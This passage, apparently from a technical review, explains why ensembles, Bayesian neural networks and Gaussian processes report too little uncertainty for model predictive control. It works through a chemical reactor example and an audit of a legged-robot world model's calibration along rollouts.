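The constant $\beta_T$ is an upper limit on how strongly the surroundings react to a change of policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset because a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. Each small policy change then keeps its guarantee, provided the constant is known. Replacing manual operation with an optimiser is one very large change, and the offset may enlarge the bound so much that the controller has no feasible plan.

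## Why ensembles and Bayesian networks report too little uncertainty

A predicted spread that was accurate on recorded data can become inaccurate under a new controller. Ensembles and Bayesian networks often predict too small a spread even before the controller changes, and the shortfall tends to grow as the plant moves away from the training data. The reasons differ because each method produces its spread differently.

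### Errors that all members share

For a given state and input, write the prediction of ensemble member $m$ as

$$\mu_m = f + b + d_m$$

where $f$ is the true mean outcome, $b$ is an error common to all members, and $d_m$ is the member's own deviation, independent of the others, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The members have $b$ in common because they learn from the same records with the same architecture and training recipe. If the records lack a variable, or the network smooths over a sharp bend in the plant's response, every member makes the same mistake. Members that share their first layers to save computation have even more in common. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which deals with networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that highly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their common prediction is wrong.

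Disagreement compares the members with their own average, so $b$ cancels. The error of the ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ keeps all of it:

$$\mu_m - \mu_* = d_m - \bar d, \qquad \mu_* - f = b + \bar d$$

Suppose that across states $b$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The error of the mean then has variance $\sigma_b^2 + s^2/M$. If the reported spread is $s$, and plant noise is left aside for now, the overconfidence ratio is

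$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{s^2} + \frac{1}{M}}$$

With five members and $\sigma_b = 3s$, this is $\sqrt{9.2}$, or about 3. An interval of one reported spread either side of the mean should contain the true value 68% of the time, but it does so only about 26% of the time.

| Shared error, $\sigma_b/s$ | Overconfidence ratio, five members | Coverage of the 68% interval | Coverage of the 95% interval |
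|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 64% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.05 | 37% | 66% |
| 3 | 3.03 | 26% | 48% |
| 5 | 5.02 | 16% | 30% |

Without shared errors, the ensemble would be underconfident, because $s$ describes a single member and the mean of five is more accurate. Training more members barely reduces the shared error, so with 100 members and $\sigma_b = 3s$ the ratio is still 3.00. The variance formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also divides by $M$ instead of $M-1$, which makes the spread of five members about 11% smaller and raises the ratio from 3.0 to 3.4.

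Plant noise weakens the effect. In the reactor example, the five forecasts for 12:02 have a variance of 0.125 K², computed with a divisor of $M-1$. The variance of the real error is the sum of 1.125 K² from a shared error three times as large as the members' own deviations, 0.025 K² from the contribution of those deviations to the error of the mean, and 0.15 K² from noise. The real error therefore has a standard deviation of 1.14 K, 2.3 times the reported spread of 0.5 K. At the tightened limit, the reactor exceeds 420 K about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

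Within the training data, the learned noise (aleatoric) term can absorb part of the shared error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a network learns this term from the gaps between its predictions and the recorded outcomes, so systematic error in the predicted mean inflates it. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve with a steep, almost noise-free part and a smooth, noisy part. On the steep part, where the networks did not recover the true curve, the aleatoric term was too large and the epistemic term stayed low.

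The errors in the epistemic and noise parts may therefore offset each other, leaving the total spread about right on the recorded data. A controller that uses only the epistemic part, for instance to stay near familiar states, doesn't benefit from this offset. Neither does a controller that moves outside the recorded data, because the network had no prediction errors to learn from there and its noise estimate is also an extrapolation.

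### What disagreement measures

Even when ensemble members share no error, their disagreement covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the predictions depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the records, but not how much they would change if the plant had produced different records.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the two components on four classification tasks with images and news articles. They made several copies of each training set, gave the records different random weights in each copy, and trained a full ensemble on every copy. They measured the training component as the variation between seeds on one copy, and the data component as the variation between copies. The training component was larger on all four tasks. The data component was 0.21 times its size on the CIFAR-10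 photographs and 0.55 times its size on a set of 900 skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the training component.

Together, these ratios imply that an ensemble captures very roughly 55% to 80% of the total. For small uncertainties, Jain and Bates's measure is proportional to a variance, so the missing part alone would give an overconfidence ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.4. A ratio of 3 would have to come mostly from shared error, which Jain and Bates's theory largely excludes because it assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. They acknowledge this assumption is doubtful for deep networks.

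Jiménez and colleagues made a similar comparison for regression. They drew 20 fresh datasets from their test curve and trained 10 networks on each to measure the full variation from both the data and the training. A ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset underestimated this variation, as did every other method they tried, including ensembles trained on resampled data. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge.

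Some of the disagreement among ensemble members may also be uninformative. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates two sources of variance that random starting weights create in very wide networks. Removing the less useful one can make an ensemble better at detecting unfamiliar data.

### Beyond the edge of the records

Each unit in a network applies a fixed curve, its activation function, to a weighted sum of its inputs. Far from the training data, the shape of that curve largely determines the forecast. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. A ReLU network is therefore made of finitely many linear pieces, and its prediction eventually becomes linear along any straight line out of the data. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*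 (2020), this happens almost immediately outside the training range. The tanh function levels off at both ends, and *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a tanh network's prediction converges to a constant far from the data.

Smoother activation functions don't avoid this. The same paper argues that its ReLU result carries over to Swish and Leaky-ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, although GELU is close to linear on one side and to zero on the other, which might suggest that the network would flatten on one side.

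Suppose the reactor's records end at 412 K, where the reaction heats the tank by 10 K a minute, and that the true heating rate grows by 5% with each further kelvin. Ensemble members with ReLU activations extrapolate at roughly the slope at the edge of the data, 0.5 K a minute per kelvin, and their slopes differ by 0.05. In the extreme case, tanh members level off right at the edge, and their predictions keep a fixed spread of 0.2 K a minute.

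| Temperature (K) | Real heating (K/min) | ReLU forecast | Error ÷ spread | Tanh forecast | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 12.2 | 12.0 ± 0.2 | 1.1 | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 11 |
| 420 | 14.9 | 14.0 ± 0.4 | 2.3 | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 25 |
| 424 | 18.2 | 16.0 ± 0.6 | 3.7 | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 41 |

The disagreement between the ReLU members grows in proportion to the distance from the data. The members extend the curve as straight lines, and their error grows at first with the square of that distance, so it overtakes the disagreement. All the members also underestimate the curve, because it bends upward and their straight lines fall below it. The controller therefore expects less heat than the reaction releases, so hot plans look safer than they are and the optimiser is more likely to choose them.

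In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) trained eight small networks on ten points of the known energy curve of a pair of atoms. The ensemble was very accurate between the points. Outside their range, the eight networks departed from the true curve in almost the same way, so their disagreement understated the error. This happened with each of the five activation functions they tried. At large distances between the atoms, tanh and sigmoid networks underestimated the energy, while ReLU networks overestimated it.

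When Kahle and Zipoli gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the eight networks' predictions spread out much more outside the data. *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions* (Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol, 2023) assigns a different function to each ensemble member and reports better results than other ensemble methods on a series of regression tasks. Mixing activation functions helps most when the networks err in opposite directions, as they did for the atoms. In the reactor, both kinds of network forecast too little heat. At 420 K, an even mixture of the two would predict 12 K a minute with a spread of about 2, so its error of 2.9 would be only about 1.5 times the spread. But that error is three times the ReLU ensemble's, so the mixture is better calibrated partly because its forecast is worse.

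### What each approximation of the posterior loses

A Bayesian neural network avoids some of these problems in principle, because its posterior includes every weight setting that fits the records, but each way of approximating the posterior loses something different.

Variational inference chooses a distribution $q$ from a simple family by maximising

$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

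The first term measures how well the weights fit the records. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes moving away from the prior. In the common mean-field version, $q$ is a separate Gaussian for every weight, so it ignores correlations between weights.

Those correlations contain much of what the network has learned. Suppose the exact posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.95. The records then determine the difference between the weights well, with a standard deviation of 0.32, but their sum poorly, with a standard deviation of 1.97. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 0.31$, so the sum and the difference both have a standard deviation of 0.44. Forecasts that depend on the difference, like those at the recorded states, become slightly too uncertain, while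 forecasts that depend on the sum become overconfident by a factor of 4.5.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved how restrictive this is for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two points $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin of the input space, on opposite sides of it, and a point $r$ closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field distribution over the weights,

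$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

This matters when a controller moves a plant between operating points, because plant records often cluster around a few steady ones. Suppose a reactor's records come from 405 K and 415 K, rescaled to −1 and +1, with the other inputs at their average values. If the epistemic spread is 0.3 K at both points, it can't exceed $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} = 0.42$ K anywhere between them, even if nothing is known about the reactor at 410 K. Monte Carlo dropout has a tighter limit. If dropout isn't applied to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so the spread between the two points can't exceed the larger of the two end values, here 0.3 K. These limits hold for every distribution in these families, so changing the optimiser or prior doesn't remove them.

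Foong and colleagues traced the problem to the approximation. They ran the same model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and with exact inference in the limit of infinitely many units, where a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process. Both gave much more uncertainty between two clusters of data than at the clusters. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) also attributes the problem to the approximation. The problem is easy to miss on ordinary test sets. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference did well on a standard regression benchmark but could fail catastrophically on a version that holds out the data in the middle.

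Whether deeper networks avoid this problem is in dispute. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both families can represent any continuous mean and variance, but training did not find such solutions in their experiments. Between the clusters, the spread from exact inference was often about ten times the spread from the approximations, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, that uncertainty disappeared. These experiments compare the approximations with exact inference, so they do not directly measure how large the real errors are.

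*Liberty or Depth* (2020) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same theorem, reporting that deeper mean-field networks do show uncertainty between clusters. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same argument using networks with 100 units per layer, where a one-layer network shows little of this uncertainty and a three-layer network shows a good deal. That work also tried a range of weightings between the data and the prior, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard one, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both sides agree that mean-field networks show less uncertainty between clusters than sampling does.

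Losing uncertainty can change which inputs rank as most uncertain, as well as the size of the estimates. Foong and colleagues started with five records from a 14-variable naval propulsion dataset, then 50 times added the record with the largest reported variance. With exact inference in the infinite-width limit, the final error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when they added records at random. With a one-layer mean-field network, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. None of the records added using the mean-field network's variance came from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

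The spread of dropout forecasts can also be a poor measure of how much evidence supports them. Foong and colleagues cite work by Osband and colleagues showing that a dropout forecast doesn't change when every training record is duplicated. For linear models with a fixed dropout rate and weight penalty, the uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

The Laplace approximation describes uncertainty near a single solution and omits other solutions that fit equally well. Its cheap diagonal form ignores correlations between weights, and the bound for mean-field networks with one hidden layer applies to it too. Last-layer methods keep the correlations but treat only the final layer as uncertain. The forecast is then $\phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the earlier layers, and its epistemic variance is

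$$\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$$

with $\Sigma$ the covariance of the final weights. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar state the same features as a familiar one, the two states get exactly the same spread. With tanh features the spread levels off away from the data, and with ReLU features it grows linearly at most, much as in an ensemble.

Sampling methods make no assumption about the posterior's shape, but they require far more computation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that sampling took several hours on eight graphics processors for small image networks. Each sample is also a complete network, and the controller would have to evaluate all of them for every plan it considers.

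### The role of the prior

Exact inference would remove these approximation errors, but the spread would still depend on the prior wherever the data are uninformative. Izmailov and colleagues proved this for the common case where some combination of the inputs never varies in the training data. The posterior for the first-layer weights along that combination is then identical to the prior.

Plants routinely produce data in which two inputs always move together. Suppose the old control system always set the coolant flow to 0.6 times the feed flow. The records then contain no information about what happens at other ratios, and a predictive controller will use other ratios as soon as doing so improves its objective. Suppose one such change would raise the temperature by 2 K, while the prior expects no effect. If the prior's standard deviation for this effect is 0.5 K, the true effect is four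 reported standard deviations from the expected one. If it is 5 K, the true effect is only 0.4 standard deviations away, but the controller will be very cautious. Tests on the old records can't distinguish between the two priors.

For ensembles, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues show that ordinary training, which penalizes large weights, sets the weights along the constant combination of inputs to zero. The members therefore agree, because they all predict that departing from the ratio has no effect. Without the penalty, those weights keep their random starting values, so the members' disagreement depends on how widely the designer spread those values. That spread acts as an unintended prior.

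Ignoring the unknown direction makes forecasts more accurate when the disturbance is irrelevant. In image tests, a Bayesian network with accurate sampling beat a single ordinary network by more than 5 percentage points on clean photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it scored 44% and the ordinary network scored 69%. The Bayesian network multiplied the corrupted inputs by weights that the training data had never constrained. These figures measure accuracy, not whether the spread was right. In a plant, a departure from the old ratio usually matters, so ignoring it leads to false confidence.

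Choosing a reasonable prior over weights is difficult because its effect on forecasts is hard to foresee. Foong and colleagues give the example of a standard normal prior on every weight, a common default. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training, when the data are scaled to vary by about 1. Scaling the prior variance of each weight by the width of its layer avoids this.

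*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) shows the same dependence with a single probability. Suppose an engineer tries a new coolant setting once and the reactor stays within its limit. With a prior that counts as $\alpha$ imaginary successes and $\alpha$ imaginary failures, the estimated probability of success after $S$ successes in $N$ trials is $(S+\alpha)/(N+2\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the estimate after this one trial approaches 100% and its uncertainty approaches zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate is 67%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Only $\alpha = 0$ gives an unbiased estimate, which is the kind of calibration that frequency-based tests favor, but it also gives the most overconfident estimate when data are scarce.

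Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on three artificial classification datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four neural-network methods, which included ensembles and dropout, consistently showed more uncertainty far from the training data. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their datasets.

### The Gaussian process for comparison

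A Gaussian process reports more uncertainty away from the data by construction. Its designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which says how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. The epistemic variance at a new input $x$, given recorded inputs $X$ and noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\bigl[k(X,X)+\sigma_n^2 I\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The subtracted term is the reduction in variance due to the records. With the usual kernels, which depend only on distance, it falls to zero far from the data, and the variance returns to its prior value. For example, with a squared-exponential kernel, a prior standard deviation of 3 K, a length scale $\ell$ of 5 K and a single noise-free record, the standard deviation at distance $d$ from the record is $3\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$. It is 0.6 K at a distance of 1 K, 2.4 K at 5 K and close to 3 K beyond 10 K.

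This variance can still be wrong because the observed outcomes affect it only through the kernel's settings, which designers usually fit to the records. If most records come from steady running, where the temperature responds gently, the fit may produce a length scale of 10 K when the correct value near the limit is 2.5 K. At 2.5 K from the last record, the Gaussian process would then report a spread of 0.74 K instead of 2.4 K, an overconfidence ratio of about 3. The spread also never rises above its prior value of 3 K, while the error in a runaway reaction can grow far larger. If the plant responds as gently outside the records as inside, or if the distance comes from an input that has no effect, the variance is too large and the controller gives up production unnecessarily. The lack of direct dependence on outcomes may also partly explain why the Gaussian process ranked errors poorly in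 the oil-spill simulations of Casado-Pérez and colleagues.

In *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues argue that neither the data nor the prior over the weights can show what happens in regions without data. They recommend staying close to the data and testing calibration there region by region.

### The case for ensembles

Ensembles remain popular partly because they need no new training algorithm and their members can train in parallel. Members that start from different random weights can also end up at different solutions, whereas variational inference and the Laplace approximation often describe only one. In the digit-recognition tests of Izmailov and colleagues, a ten-member ensemble of convolutional networks kept more than 90% accuracy on images with added fog or changed brightness, while one version of the Bayesian network did no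 better than guessing. Jain and Bates also found that ranking test cases by the ensemble's estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the training component, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. This ranking is useful to a controller that needs only to know which states are riskier.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. The image classifiers in an ensemble do disagree more on unfamiliar images. But they disagreed almost equally on familiar and unfamiliar images that left the individual networks equally unsure. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that the extra uncertainty on unfamiliar images comes from the individual networks, not from disagreement between them, and that a larger single network could match the ensemble. They accept that an ensemble is a convenient way to improve on its members.

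The result may not carry over fully to a predictive controller. A classifier outputs probabilities, which can move towards an even split on an unfamiliar image. The corresponding output in regression is the learned noise variance. The network fits this variance to its errors on the training records, and nothing makes it grow where there are no records. Only the disagreement between ensemble members then reflects missing data, and it reflects only part of the resulting error.

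## Tests on recorded data

Shared errors and rough approximations tend to make a reported spread too small, and measurements are needed to show by how much. The easiest way to measure this is to replay recorded data. An engineer gives the model a recorded state and the inputs that followed, then compares its forecasts and spreads with what the system did. The forecasts do not influence the data, so the test covers the model but not the controller.

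Many early tests scored single predictions by classifiers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on test data increasingly different from the training data, such as images with heavier and heavier corruption. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and deep ensembles degraded least. A classifier's answer doesn't affect which image it receives next, whereas a plant model predicts continuous quantities and its errors can build up along a rollout.

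### Ranking errors in simulated robots

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested regression models of two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In offline model-based reinforcement learning, a policy trains inside a model fitted to a fixed dataset. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, much as an MPC designer adds a penalty to the cost for spread in the predictions. Lu and colleagues computed several existing penalties from the same ensembles to see which best tracked the model's true error.

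Lu and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they trained the model on records from one policy and scored it on records from other policies in the same environment. In the second, they looked for the model's weaknesses by training policies inside it with no penalty and keeping the five whose return it overestimated most. They then used these policies to generate trajectories in the model. For every step, they set the physics simulator to the same state, applied the same action and recorded the true next state.

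The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. It is 1 if the two quantities order the cases the same way and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' records | HalfCheetah, model rollouts | Hopper, other policies' records | Hopper, model rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble's forecast | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
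| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate of any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ordinary ensemble standard deviation, which combines the members' disagreement with their learned noise, did best or tied for best in every column. Lu and colleagues think the two weakest penalties do poorly because they depend heavily on how well each member estimates its whole distribution. A badly chosen formula can therefore lose useful information that the ensemble contains.

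On HalfCheetah, the ranking was clearly worse on the rollouts than on the other policies' records. The optimised policies may have found places where the ensemble members agreed on wrong predictions. There was no such drop on Hopper, so the size of the effect depends on the system. Lu and colleagues also report that the better penalties follow the model's error more closely than they follow the distance from the training data. These penalties can be small far from the data if the model happens to extrapolate well there, which would not happen with a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel.

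These correlations do not measure whether the uncertainty estimates match the errors in scale. The simulator also restarted from the model's own state at every step, so the errors are one-step errors. They do not include how far a long rollout has already drifted from the real trajectory.

### An audit of a released robot model

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measures the scale and ranking of uncertainty estimates along whole rollouts. It tests the Robotic World Model, a neural simulator that Li, Krause and Hutter built for a four-legged robot, and its uncertainty-aware successor, RWM-U. The network uses the last 32 states and actions to predict the next state, 0.02 seconds later. Each state has 45 components, including joint positions and velocities. RWM-U has five output heads and uses the standard deviation of their mean predictions as a penalty on the reward. Policies train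 on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

Singh cut the ten released 20-second episodes into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. For each, the model received 32 steps of history and forecast the remaining 368 from its own predictions and the recorded actions. The file contains 9,609 usable training windows, but windows that start one step apart are nearly identical, so the sample size for long forecasts is 20.

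The released files do not record which data the published network was trained on, so it may have been scored partly on its own training episodes. Singh also rebuilt the model and trained new versions with two episodes withheld. Before training, the rebuilt code reproduced the original's losses and gradients exactly. The two withheld episodes give only four independent trajectories, and even a result in the same direction on all four has a two-sided p-value of 1/8. Singh later repeated the main comparisons on five splits, so that every episode was withheld once. He committed most decision rules to version control before he had the relevant results, and he reports the outcomes that contradicted his expectations.

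The results include two measures of scale. The first is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within one spread of the forecast, which should be 68.27% for Gaussian errors. The second is the mean absolute error divided by the mean spread, which should be 0.80 because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian error is 0.80 standard deviations. Dividing the second measure by 0.80 gives roughly the overconfidence ratio. Each figure is an average over all steps up to the one named.

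| Steps forecast | Released model: error ÷ spread | Coverage | Rebuilt model, shared layers: error ÷ spread | Coverage | Five independent networks: error ÷ spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 2.1 | 35.9% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 6.3 | 14.1% | 3.4 | 22.6% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 8.0 | 10.8% | 4.4 | 17.9% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 10.5 | 8.2% | 5.2 | 15.3% |
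| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 13.0 | 6.3% | 5.1 | 15.0% |

The table's figures for the released model cover all ten episodes, while those for the other models cover only the two withheld episodes. On those two episodes, the released model's ratio at 100 steps is 25.7, so the difference between the models is slightly smaller than in the table.

All three ensembles are overconfident at every horizon, even at one step, before errors can accumulate. The ensemble of five independent networks is the best calibrated of the three and the closest to a standard deep ensemble. Over 100 steps, its mean error is 5.2 times its mean spread, and the interval that should contain 68.27% of outcomes contains 15.31%. The ratio of mean error to mean spread should be 0.80, so the spread is about 6.5 times too small. If the errors were Gaussian, a margin of 1.645 spreads, meant to be breached 5% of the time, would be breached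 about 40% of the time. At one step, the spread is about 1.75 times too small, and the same margin would be breached about 17% of the time.

The rebuilt model with shared layers does worse because its members are barely separate models. They are five small heads that read the output of one recurrent network, and each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Replacing them with five independently trained networks halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps. The spread grew by a factor of 1.65 and the error shrank by a factor of 1.23, so nearly a third of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from better forecasts. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and when Singh matched the sizes, the remaining gain was too small to detect with four trajectories. Most of the overconfidence remained with either design, as expected if the networks have some errors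 in common.

At 100 steps, the rebuilt models' ratio of error to spread was about a third lower on episodes they had trained on than on withheld ones, so testing on the training records would have understated the miscalibration. Singh found no clear difference at one step.

The released evaluation code paired each state with the action from one step too early, which alone raised the released model's one-step error by 55%. The same mistake is easy to make with plant records, because valves and analysers respond with delays.

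### A variance that training drives to zero

Each head also outputs a noise variance, which RWM-U reports but leaves out of the penalty. In the released model the corresponding standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The developers read the low value as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. Singh traces it to the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the real outcome $y$. On average, this loss is

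$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\bigr] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Any positive $\sigma$ adds to the loss, so training pushes it towards zero however noisy the data are. The negative log-likelihood avoids this, because it punishes a spread that is too small.

Singh checked the explanation on artificial data whose noise level varied 25-fold across the input range. Training with the sampled loss made the estimated standard deviation about 22 times too small and almost constant. Training the same network with the likelihood recovered the typical noise level to within about 2%, but captured little of the variation. Singh also examined ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output and found the sampled loss in only one, where it was optional. The fault is probably rare, but where it occurs, a designer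 who adds the learned noise to the epistemic variance in a back-off would omit nearly all of the aleatoric part.

### How the spread travels along a rollout

In the released model, the error grows much faster along a rollout than the spread. On the withheld pair, the error grew 13-fold between the first step and the 368th, while the spread grew only 1.6-fold. The main cause is that the code averages the ensemble's five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all five heads. The heads therefore start each step from the same state and can disagree only about that step.

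Suppose five networks each misjudge the reactor's heating rate by a constant amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation of 0.3 K a minute. If the controller feeds each network its own forecasts, the standard deviation of the five forecasts is 3 K after ten minutes. If it instead averages the forecasts every minute and feeds the average to all five networks, the standard deviation stays at 0.3 K, but the error of the average accumulates. If the networks' errors are independent, the standard deviation of that error is $0.3/\sqrt{5} = 0.13$ K after one minute and 1.3 K after ten. The overconfidence ratio is then about 4.5, even though the networks have no error in common.

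Singh reran the forecasts, feeding each ensemble member its own predictions. For the released model, this raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33% and closed about three quarters of the gap between error and spread, measured on a logarithmic scale. On the five splits, coverage was 42% for the rebuilt models with shared layers and 48% for ensembles of three independent networks. An ensemble of five independent networks reached 60% on the withheld pair, the best result in the study, but this test used only four trajectories.

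This change needs no new data or training, but it doesn't fix the one-step shortfall, because both methods give the same spread at one step. An MPC designer who feeds ensemble forecasts back into the model faces the same choice between methods. Unlike the evaluation code, RWM-U's policy training carries a single member's prediction forward in each simulated environment, and Singh did not test that version.

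A one-step test can also favour the model that forecasts worse over many steps. Singh compared two ways of training the same network, one on recorded inputs and one on its own multi-step forecasts. The network trained on recorded inputs had slightly lower error one step ahead on short windows, but at 368 steps its error was 5.9 times larger than the other's, and it was worse on all ten episodes.

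### Ranking within and between rollouts

The released model's uncertainty estimates rank its errors much better than they predict their size. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between the penalty and the total error was 0.90. Part of this correlation could arise because both quantities tend to grow along a rollout, in which case a step counter would also rank errors well. However, the spread did better than a step counter at every horizon of 8 steps or more. When Singh cut the data into 70 shorter pieces, the spread had a linear correlation of 0.68 with error, compared with 0.40 for the size of the state change the model predicts, another signal that needs no extra computation.

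A high correlation across many rollouts doesn't guarantee the ranking that a controller needs. At 12:01 the reactor's controller compares coolant plans that all start from the same state. Suppose it has three plans in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Spread for plans A, B, C (K) | Real error for plans A, B, C (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Feed change | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 |
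| Near the limit | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 |
| Start-up | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 |

Across all twelve cases, the rank correlation between spread and forecast error is 0.89. But within every condition it is −1, so a controller that penalises spread would always favour plan A, which has the worst forecast of the three plans.

The effect also appears in Singh's data, though it is less extreme. About half of the link between spread and error over the full 368 steps came from differences between whole trajectories, because some trajectories are harder to forecast and the ensemble also disagrees more on them. After he removed the average for each trajectory and for each forecast step, the linear correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.42. The corrected correlation was 0.39 at 100 steps. It was smaller at 8 and 32 steps, where the confidence intervals included zero. The spread is therefore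 better at identifying a difficult rollout than the moment when a rollout goes wrong. None of these correlations compares alternative plans from the same state, because each recorded trajectory has only one sequence of actions.

### A multiplier for each horizon

If the ranking is good and only the scale is wrong, rescaling the spread should help. Singh fitted a multiplier to bring coverage to 68.27% on nine episodes, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this until each episode had been held out once. He tested both a single multiplier, fitted at the first step and used at every horizon, and a separate multiplier for each horizon. The table gives the released model's coverage on the held-out episodes.

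| Steps forecast | Fitted multiplier across the ten rotations | No multiplier | One constant multiplier | One multiplier per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 to 6.8 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 10.4 to 12.4 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% |
| 32 | 16.4 to 18.8 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 28.9 to 31.9 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% |
| 368 | 40.3 to 43.0 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% |

A single constant multiplier can't correct the shortfall, because the shortfall grows with the horizon, from a factor of 6 or 7 to more than 40. A tuned penalty weight in an MPC objective is also constant, so it can't correct for this growth either. Using a separate multiplier for each horizon brings the one-spread interval almost exactly to its target.

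The tails are still too heavy after rescaling. In a calibrated Gaussian forecast, 95.45% of outcomes should fall within two rescaled spreads of the forecast, but 86.3% did at one step and 83.5% over 100 steps. If the misses divide evenly between the two sides, outcomes would exceed a limit two rescaled spreads above the forecast about 8% of the time at 100 steps instead of 2.3%. Back-offs depend on the tails, so a multiplier fitted to the middle of the distribution can leave the safety margin too thin.

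The released model may have trained on all ten episodes. If so, the near-perfect column shows only that a multiplier carries over between episodes in the network's training data. Singh's rebuilt ensembles allow a stricter test, on an episode used to fit neither the network nor the multiplier. He fitted the multipliers on one of the two withheld episodes and scored them on the other. Coverage came within ten points of the target in 17 of 36 cases, where a case is one multiplier scored on one held-out unit at one horizon. Across the five splits the count was 72 of 180, and the method did not restore calibration by the rule he had fixed beforehand.

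Averaged over all the splits, coverage at 100 steps was nevertheless 67%, close to perfect, because intervals that were too wide on some episodes offset intervals that were too narrow on others. An operator running one production campaign at a time could still get intervals that are too wide or too narrow for that campaign.

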